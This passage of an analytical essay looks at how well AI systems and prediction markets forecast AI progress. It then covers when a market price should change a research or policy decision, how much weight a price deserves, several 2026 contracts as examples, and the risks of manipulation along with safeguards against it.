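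ForecastBench compares such systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically tied with superforecasters in July 2026. Cassi's system also became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a RAND forecasting project. But the superforecasters had last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute had to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions.

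Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot when scored individually. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus tournament in August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the leading systems, Preseen, and had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete.

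AI systems have probably also caught up with the ordinary Metaculus crowd. By May 2026, standard models with no special forecasting software were approaching the crowd's accuracy, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Metaculus had earlier estimated that such software helps as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

These contests don't compare AI systems with market prices. The evidence for that comparison is mostly what founders say about their own trading. One founder told Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If this is true, the system found many wrong prices. But people whose bots lost money have less reason to mention it. The profits also don't show that the bot was more accurate than the market on average, because a trader can ignore contracts whose prices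 look right.

Good forecasting results on other topics don't seem to carry over to AI itself. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Alexander writes that these forecasters have underestimated AI every year, although some experts don't think forecasting AI poses a special problem. One missed acceleration could account for much of the underestimation.

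AI forecasters could still answer questions that markets handle badly. Alexander paid $8 for a researched forecast on a subject too obscure for any exchange, and it took five minutes. A user can also ask an AI what a policy would cause, without the misleading signal that a government's choice creates in a conditional market. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can replay a saved game with one decision changed to see what that decision caused.

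### When bots trade

A bot that is usually right should make prices more accurate by trading, as any well-informed trader does. Bots can also watch hundreds of small markets that no skilled person would bother with, including thinly traded contracts on AI. The founder with the $2 million said the AI had already taken most of the easy profits on Kalshi and that similar systems were now competing for the rest. This is consistent with bots correcting prices, but it is one trader's account, and there seems to be no published study of whether bots have made prices more accurate.

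Many bots may make the same mistake because they often run on the same few language models and read the same news. Correlated errors limit the gain from averaging bots, just as correlated outcomes limit how much we can learn about a crowd's calibration from a long list of AI questions. If ten bots are equally accurate and any two of their errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging them leaves 28% of a single bot's average squared error. With a correlation of 0.8, 82% remains. Nobody has published the correlation for bots that trade on AI contracts. Adding more bots can also make a forecast worse if the extra ones are poor. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals, while a team of the best ten almost matched them.

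If trading bots share an error, their wealth could make its effect on prices worse. Bots that win money on elections and economic figures can bet more on everything else, including AI progress, where their judgment has been poor. A specialist who knows better can bet against them on a contract that resolves next month, but few would lock up money for years to bet against them on whether AGI arrives by 2035.

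### Where direct comparisons exist

LEAP puts the same AI questions to experts, superforecasters and the public, so their records are directly comparable. ForecastBench and Metaculus allow the same comparison between people and AI systems, mostly on subjects other than AI. Comparisons between a market and experts on AI are very rare. In one, the LiveBench coding contract, Kalshi's traders rated Anthropic's chances much higher than a panel of experts did, but the contract will provide only a single result.

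A real-money market, LEAP, the AI Digest respondents and a timeline model never seem to have all forecast the same set of AI questions. Their AGI dates don't allow a comparison either, because each uses its own definition and none has resolved. The Millennium problems come closest to a common test, and everyone failed it, including Todd, who gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Metaculus's median of 2031 was the least wrong date, but it was for a solution by anyone, not just by AI, and its users answered almost a year after the AI researchers did.

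The entries on records below cover only AI, and the first two rows draw on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Source | Usual horizon | Incentive to be right | Record on AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-money markets | Days to about four years | Profit | Good in the few short-term cases; almost untested beyond a year | Thin trading and badly matched contracts |
| Metaculus crowd | Weeks to decades | Points, reputation and some prizes | Informative up to 2023; far too slow on mathematics | Little reward for correcting distant forecasts |
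| AI Digest survey | One year | A place in the ranking | Close on most benchmarks; revenue too low by almost half | Respondents chose themselves |
| LEAP | Months to 2100 | Reputation, but no trading profit | Too slow on mathematics, coding and revenue | AGI question depends on the panel's own later opinion |
| Survey of AI researchers | Years to decades | Very little | About 28 years late on a Millennium problem | Skill at building AI isn't skill at forecasting it |
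| AI Futures Project | One to several years | Reputation | Scenario slightly too fast; model missed the 2026 speed-up | Relies heavily on one estimate about one company |
| Real interest rates | Up to 30 years | Very large profits | Nothing to score yet | Good AI news could move them either way |
| Share prices | 10 to 20 years | Very large profits | Nothing to score yet | Mix growth, interest rates and insurance |
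| AI forecasters | Days to months | Contest rankings and trading profits | Too slow, like the best human forecasters | Many systems may share the same errors |

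## When should a market probability change a research or policy decision?

A market probability should change a decision only if it moves the planner's own estimate past the point where a different option becomes better. That point depends on what the options cost and achieve, so planners can work it out before they look at the market.

### When is a precaution worth its cost?

Suppose a regulator could spend $10 million on an emergency team that would prevent a $100 million loss if a serious AI incident happened this year. If the incident has a chance p of happening, the team saves p × $100 million on average. Hiring it makes sense when

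p > C ÷ L

where C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it prevents. The threshold here is 10%. If the price of a contract on such an incident rises from 20% to 35%, the regulator should hire the team at either price, so the rise changes nothing. A rise from 8% to 12% would attract less attention but could change the decision. If the team could prevent only half of the loss, the threshold would be 20%.

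Relying on a wrong market price costs little when the true chance is close to the threshold. If the true chance is 12% and the regulator goes without the team because it trusts a price of 8%, that decision costs $2 million on average, which is the $12 million expected loss minus the $10 million saved. If the true chance is 40%, the same decision costs $30 million on average.

Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, looks for forecasts that are "action-guiding". Its *Request for Proposals* on AI forecasting tools gives an example that usually isn't, in which a candidate's chance of winning an election moves from 45% to 60%. The election may matter a great deal, but most people would do the same thing at either probability.

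### Choosing between two research projects

A funder has enough money for one of two projects, and their value depends on when AGI arrives.

| | AGI by 2030 | No AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Project A: better monitoring of today's models | 10 | 2 |
| Project B: training new safety researchers | 1 | 6 |

If the probability of AGI by 2030 is p, project A is worth 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, on average. Project B is worth p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 5p. The two are equal when p is 4/13, so A is better when p is above about 31%.

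Now suppose the funder puts the chance at 20%, while a contract on exactly this question trades at 40 cents. B is better if the funder is right (5.0 to 3.6), but A is better if the traders are right (5.2 to 4.0), so the funder has to decide how much weight to give the price.

One common way to combine two probabilities is to average their log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p ÷ (1 − p). A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, the funder's 20% has −1.39, and the market's 40% has −0.41. If the market gets a weight w, then

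combined log-odds = (1 − w) × (−1.39) + w × (−0.41)

Equal weights give combined log-odds of −0.90, or a probability of 29%, so the funder still chooses B. The threshold of 31% has log-odds of −0.81, which the combined figure reaches when w is about 0.59. The funder should therefore switch to A only if the market deserves more than about 59% of the weight.

If the funder averaged the probabilities themselves, a weight of 0.54 would be enough. The choice of method matters more for rare events. The plain average of 1% and 20% is 10.5%, but averaging the log-odds gives 4.8%, because each doubling of the odds counts equally, whether from 1% to about 2% or from 33% to 50%.

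Averaging suits forecasters who have seen much the same evidence. If two people start at 50%, see unrelated evidence and each arrive at 70%, their average is 70%, but someone who had seen all the evidence would be at 84%. Funders and traders mostly read the same AI news, so averaging their estimates is usually safer.

### How much weight has the market earned?

In principle, the best weight depends on how large each side's errors tend to be and how often both make the same ones. Let f be the funder's typical error in log-odds, m the market's, and ρ the correlation between them. If neither side leans consistently in one direction, the weight on the market that gives the smallest average squared error is

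w = (f² − ρfm) ÷ (f² + m² − 2ρfm)

If the errors are unrelated and equally large, w is 0.5. For w to be 0.59, the market's typical error must be about a sixth smaller than the funder's. If the market's typical error is twice the funder's, w falls to 0.2. If the errors also have a correlation of 0.5, w is zero, because traders then add nothing to what the funder already knows.

Nobody can estimate these numbers well for AI because so few similar questions have resolved, so people choose weights by judgment. For its 2023 review of AI timelines, Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated on this problem, then averaged their answers.

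| Forecast | Weight | Chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2030 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 0.40 | 28% | 2043 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.23 | 29% | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 15% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 24% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | 0.08 | 12% | 2059 |
| Weighted average of log-odds | | 25% | 2045 |

Epoch AI gave Metaculus, a crowd forecast rather than a market price, a weight of 0.23 among forecasts based on judgment, and weighted mathematical models separately. Including Metaculus hardly changed the result. Recalculating from the rounded figures gives 24% by 2030 with Metaculus and 22% without it, because Samotsvety had nearly the same forecast and much more weight. Epoch AI warned that the models' combined timeline depended on the weights and even more on the method of averaging. The forecasts also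 used different definitions of AGI.

No funder or government seems to have since published the weight it gives to a market price.

### Funding some of each

A funder who can divide the money doesn't have to choose one project. If each dollar achieves as much as the last, splitting the money never has a higher average value than funding only the better project, but it protects against the worst result. Funding half of each project is worth 5.5 if AGI comes by 2030 and 4 if it doesn't, while funding only B could be worth just 1.

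However, the first dollars often achieve the most. Suppose results grow with the square root of spending, so half the money achieves 71% of what the full sum would. The best share of the money to put into A is then 34% for a funder who puts the probability at 20%, and 63% for one who puts it at 40%. If the funder at 20% gives the market half the weight, the best share rises from 34% to 47%, although the same change made no difference to the all-or-nothing choice.

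Dividing the money also reduces the loss from a wrong forecast. If the true chance is 40%, a funder who acted on a forecast of 20% and split the money loses 4% of the value that the best split would have achieved. A funder who put everything into B achieves 23% less than A would have. Market prices are therefore more useful for adjusting a portfolio, which requires less confidence in them, than for choosing one project.

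### Tests for a usable price

A planner can use six tests to decide how much weight a price deserves.

The horizon matters because the price of a distant event can be consistent with a range of beliefs about its probability, and the planner's threshold may fall within that range. If traders could earn 10% a year elsewhere, Kalshi's price of 44% for an AGI announcement before 2030 is consistent with beliefs from 29% to 56%. The funder's threshold of 31% is within that range, so the funder can't decide from this price alone.

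A planner can judge a market's depth by calculating how much it would cost to push the price across their threshold. Waiting to see whether a jump lasts also helps. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) compares two jumps in Donald Trump's price on Polymarket during the 2024 presidential campaign. Someone who acted within minutes would have treated them alike, since the price rose 11.1 percentage points after the June debate and 10.9 points after the assassination attempt in July. The July rise lasted, but four hours after the June rise the price was only 2.0 points above where it had started.

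Nechepurenko combines three features of a price move into an index:

index = persistence × one-sidedness × breadth

The index is meant to predict when politicians, donors and journalists will react to a price, not whether the price is accurate. Persistence compares price changes over 30 minutes with those over 5 minutes, one-sidedness measures the imbalance between buying and selling, and breadth is lower when a few traders dominate. The debate scored about 0.15 and the assassination attempt about 0.68, though Nechepurenko had to assume the breadth figures. One-sided trading raises the score, but a manipulator in a thin market can also produce it, so a planner should look at persistence and breadth and ignore the rest.

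How closely a contract matches the decision can matter more than how accurate its price is. If the contract pays out on a different event from the one the planner cares about, the planner has to estimate how the two events are related, and that estimate may affect the decision more than the price does.

A planner should also check who could influence the outcome, the measurement or the ruling, and whether they could gain from it.

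A market's track record is most informative when it covers similar questions over a similar time horizon. A good record on elections, or on AI leaderboards two weeks ahead, is weak evidence that the market's AGI forecasts are accurate.

The remaining test is whether the price adds information to the sources the planner already uses. In the Asterisk essay, Schwarz found that 85% of the money in markets that help people interpret news was on US interest rates. Forecasts of those rates were already available from futures traders, surveys and economists, so the markets' main benefit was speed. A contract on the leading AI model likewise adds little if its price mostly follows the public leaderboard.

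### A model release, a law and an AGI date

Three contracts from 2026 show how these tests work. Polymarket's *GPT-7 released by...?* showed, around September, a 26% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-7 by the end of June 2027 and a 76% chance by the end of that year. Its trading volume was only $4,679. Trading in release contracts tends to come late. The Information reported in 2025 that bets on one OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million around the time of its release.

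Suppose a team that tests new models for dangerous abilities could reserve staff for the first half of 2027 for $50,000, and would lose $500,000 worth of useful work if GPT-7 came out while it was unprepared. Reserving staff is worth the cost if the chance of a release in that period is above 10%, so the team should do it even if the true chance is 13%, half the market's 26%. The contract pays only if the model's name includes "GPT" and a version number of 7 or higher, so a much stronger model with a lower number wouldn't count. The team would want to test that model too, which strengthens the case for reserving staff.

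The contract for the previous model shows the risk of following daily price changes. In August 2026, Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*, which had a volume of $7,800, priced a release by 30 September at 43 cents, down 13.5 cents in a day. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the price had moved the wrong way.

Kalshi's contract on AI regulation was at 32% in March 2026, according to Solflare. By early June it was at 17%, and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* showed $31 of trading in the previous day and $7,100 in total. Polymarket's similar contract was at 13% at the end of May. It was more heavily traded, with 597 traders and $96,465 in volume, according to Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*. Kalshi's rules also count some restrictions on foreign AI products, which may explain part of the gap between the two probabilities.

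Similar prices on two separate exchanges offer some reassurance, but the contracts fit many decisions poorly. A federal law that banned chatbots from one narrow use would count, while one that only made companies publish safety plans and report incidents probably would not. A state legislature may care most whether Congress will override state AI laws, which neither contract covers.

Even if the market's question had matched the decision exactly, the fall from 32% to 17% might not have changed what to do. Suppose a state could spend $200,000 drafting rules that would be worth $1 million to its residents unless a federal law made them redundant. Drafting is worthwhile as long as the chance of such a law is below 80%, so it would be worthwhile at either 32% or 17%.

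For the AGI date, the funder could look at Kalshi's 44% for an announcement by OpenAI before 2030. OpenAI decides whether to make the announcement, and Solflare lists the company as the source for verifying the outcome. The funder cares about AGI itself, so the price needs converting:

chance of AGI = 0.44 × (chance that an announced AGI is real) + 0.56 × (chance that AGI arrives without an OpenAI announcement)

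The choice between A and B depends on what share of such announcements would be real, which the market doesn't provide. If half would be real, and there is a 10% chance of AGI arriving without an announcement, the probability of AGI is 28% and B is better. If 70% would be real, the probability is 36% and A is better.

The weights in the last row are judgments for someone with no inside information.

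| Test | GPT-7 by June 2027 | Federal AI law in 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon when priced | About nine months | Seven to nine months | More than three and a half years |
| Depth | Very thin so far | Very thin on Kalshi, better on Polymarket | Hard to judge from the price alone |
| Fit | Good for planning tests | Poor for most state decisions | Poor for research planning |
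| Who can influence it | OpenAI | Congress and the president | OpenAI, which also verifies it |
| Record on similar questions | A few cases, mixed | Very little on AI laws | One resolved contract |
| Adds to other sources | Possibly | A quick summary of political news | Little beside detailed timeline forecasts |
| Rough weight | About a half | About a third | A tenth or less |

If the funder gave Kalshi's 44% a weight of one tenth, its estimate would rise only from 20% to 22%. Even if an announcement by OpenAI were the same thing as AGI, the funder would have to give Kalshi's figure half the weight to reach the threshold.

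### Who uses these prices?

The strongest official endorsement of prediction markets comes from economics. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared Kalshi's forecasts with surveys and financial markets and judged them valuable to researchers and policymakers. Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) reports that Kalshi had a perfect record of forecasting the Fed's interest-rate decisions a day ahead, though economists already know a lot by then. The staff paper recommends Kalshi's prices as a benchmark for monetary policy, but that doesn't mean the Fed has set a rate because of them.

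Schwarz found little sign that institutions use market prices, even on subjects with plenty of trading. No hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted Kalshi's COVID forecasts. Schwarz, who used to work at Metaculus, says it published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years with minimal effect on institutions. Individuals have acted on forecasts, as Schwarz did in February 2020 by cancelling a trip after learning about COVID-19 from Metaculus. Schwarz thinks the 196 markets on tariffs could guide business decisions, unlike the AI markets.

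In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute writes that the institute's work has informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards and has reached senior national security officials. Most of the details are confidential. One public example comes from a forecasting tournament rather than a prediction market. Participants expected most existing AI benchmarks to be largely solved within a few years, which helped persuade Coefficient Giving to fund the development of better ones.

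The chief executive thinks markets are poorly suited to judging policies and forecasting distant or unlikely events. Traders also profit by keeping their reasoning private, and an anonymous crowd is hard to cite in a government report. The institute sells an alternative to markets, so it has an interest in this argument, but the evidence on AI contracts supports most of it.

A former top-ranked Manifold forecaster makes a harsher argument in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. The forecaster estimates that effective altruist donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and argues that this spending hasn't demonstrably improved decisions. The institute can't use its confidential examples to rebut this publicly. One reply to the essay adds that influence isn't necessarily good, since bad forecasts could have made the companies' safety policies worse.

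Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, but this doesn't show that it has stopped valuing forecasts. It still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, and its staff often forecast the results of their own grants.

Scenarios are another way to plan for AI. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* builds several possible futures from six critical uncertainties, so that officials can check whether a policy would work in each. Officials across government have widely used an earlier set. Scenarios avoid false precision, but if a policy works in only one of them, officials need to know how likely that one is. A market price or an expert forecast could help them estimate this.

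The institute's chief executive writes that government officials increasingly mention prediction markets. Still, there seems to be no public case of a government or funder changing an AI decision because of a market price.

### What prices added to the news about Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his statement would have cut the company off from much of the computing power it rents, because Amazon and Microsoft are military contractors. Anthropic replied that the label affected only the use of its models in military contracts.

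Traders' reactions suggested the threat was much smaller than it sounded. Astral Codex Ten reports that a contract tracking Anthropic's expected value at its IPO fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then rose to 83%. Another market put the chance that the designation would stick at 28%.

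These prices are evidence of how traders expected the Pentagon to enforce the rule. If a designation that stuck would destroy 80% of Anthropic's value, a 28% chance of that should have lowered the company's expected value by about $123 billion. But the contract showed no lasting fall, so traders must have expected either much milder enforcement or gains elsewhere that offset the loss. Anthropic did gain publicity, and its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's App Store.

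Scott Alexander was persuaded by a view he says he wouldn't otherwise have considered. His verdict of "no effect" is slightly overstated, because the Polymarket price had regained only half its loss. But later events fit the traders' view that Anthropic would survive. By November, the range rated most likely on Polymarket for the company's value at its public offering was $1.50 to $1.75 trillion.

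A business deciding whether to drop Claude could have learned something from these prices that wasn't in the announcements. It would have done better to wait a few days, since the early fall exaggerated the danger. The company's value also suited a market unusually well, because traders could follow it closely and many people had a financial interest in it.

### What happens when people act on a price

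Someone who knows a decision depends on a price has a reason to manipulate that price. CryptoRank's *While Clarity Act remains unpassed Fed eyes Kalshi for policy signals* raises this concern about the Fed and calls it an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

The reward for manipulating a market can be far greater than the cost. Suppose a funder announces that it will give $10 million to project A if the market probability of AGI by 2030 is above 31%, and it is currently 25%. In a market run by Hanson's automated market maker with a liquidity parameter of b = $1,000, pushing the probability to 35% costs $143. If 25% was correct, the expected loss is $23. The team behind project A could easily afford that, and in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, most of the price change from a similar push remained a week later.

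Acting on a price can also make it wrong. Suppose inspections would cut the chance of a serious AI accident from 30% to 10%, and a regulator promises to carry them out if the price goes above 20 cents. Then no price is correct. At 30 cents, traders expect inspections, so a share is worth only 10 cents and they sell. At 10 cents, they expect no inspections, so a share is worth 30 cents and they buy.

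A gradual response solves this problem. If the regulator does no inspections at 10 cents, all of them at 30 cents and a proportionate number in between, the price can settle at 20 cents. The regulator then does half the inspections, and if each one reduces the risk by the same amount, the chance of an accident is 20%. But that price already reflects the expected inspections, so someone who took it for the risk without them would underestimate that risk by a third.

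Some prices could instead help bring about the event. If traders thought a rival country was likely to reach AGI first, a government might spend more on its own programme, and AGI could arrive sooner. Nechepurenko argues that prices influence politicians, donors and journalists much more than ordinary voters. Polymarket's odds that Joe Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to roughly 50% by the day after the June 2024 debate, and party leaders could see them while deciding whether to keep supporting him. But the leaders had also seen the debate, so this doesn't show that the odds changed anyone's mind. Earlier research cited in Nechepurenko's paper found that the effects of public forecasts are mixed and often overstated.

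### Safeguards

Averaging the price over several weeks stops anyone from changing a decision with one well-timed trade. It offers less protection in thin AI markets, where a single trade can distort the price for weeks. Private funders can also make manipulation harder by keeping their thresholds secret, but this is more difficult for public agencies, which usually have to explain their decisions.

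Making the decision depend less on the price helps more. Suppose the funder in the earlier example gives the market a weight of 0.3 and divides the $10 million between the two projects, each of which has diminishing returns. Pushing the price from 25% to 35% then moves only about $370,000 to project A. That is still far more than $143, so the funder would also need to ban applicants from trading, which is hard to enforce when people trade under pseudonyms.

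A funder could also pay for a deeper market. With b = $100,000, the same push would cost $14,310, and anyone who knew that 25% was right could expect to earn about $2,300 by reversing it, but the funder could lose up to $69,315. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, points out that everyone else would get the information free, so few organisations have a reason to pay.

Buterin would rather attract people who want insurance. Astral Codex Ten reports that two people from Manifold have announced MNX, an exchange for AI-related contracts, for this purpose. One of its contracts covers the highest score an AI will reach on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the end of the year. Such a contract could suit research planning better than one on whether AGI will be announced, though people who buy insurance will often pay more than the true odds justify.

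The safest arrangement is for a price to trigger a review instead of a payment. When the price crosses a set threshold, staff can look for the news behind the move, check whether a few accounts caused it, and ask an expert panel the same question. Someone who manipulated the price would then achieve little more than prompting a review. Staff should write down the threshold and their own estimate beforehand, because otherwise they can easily find reasons to trust the price only when they like it.
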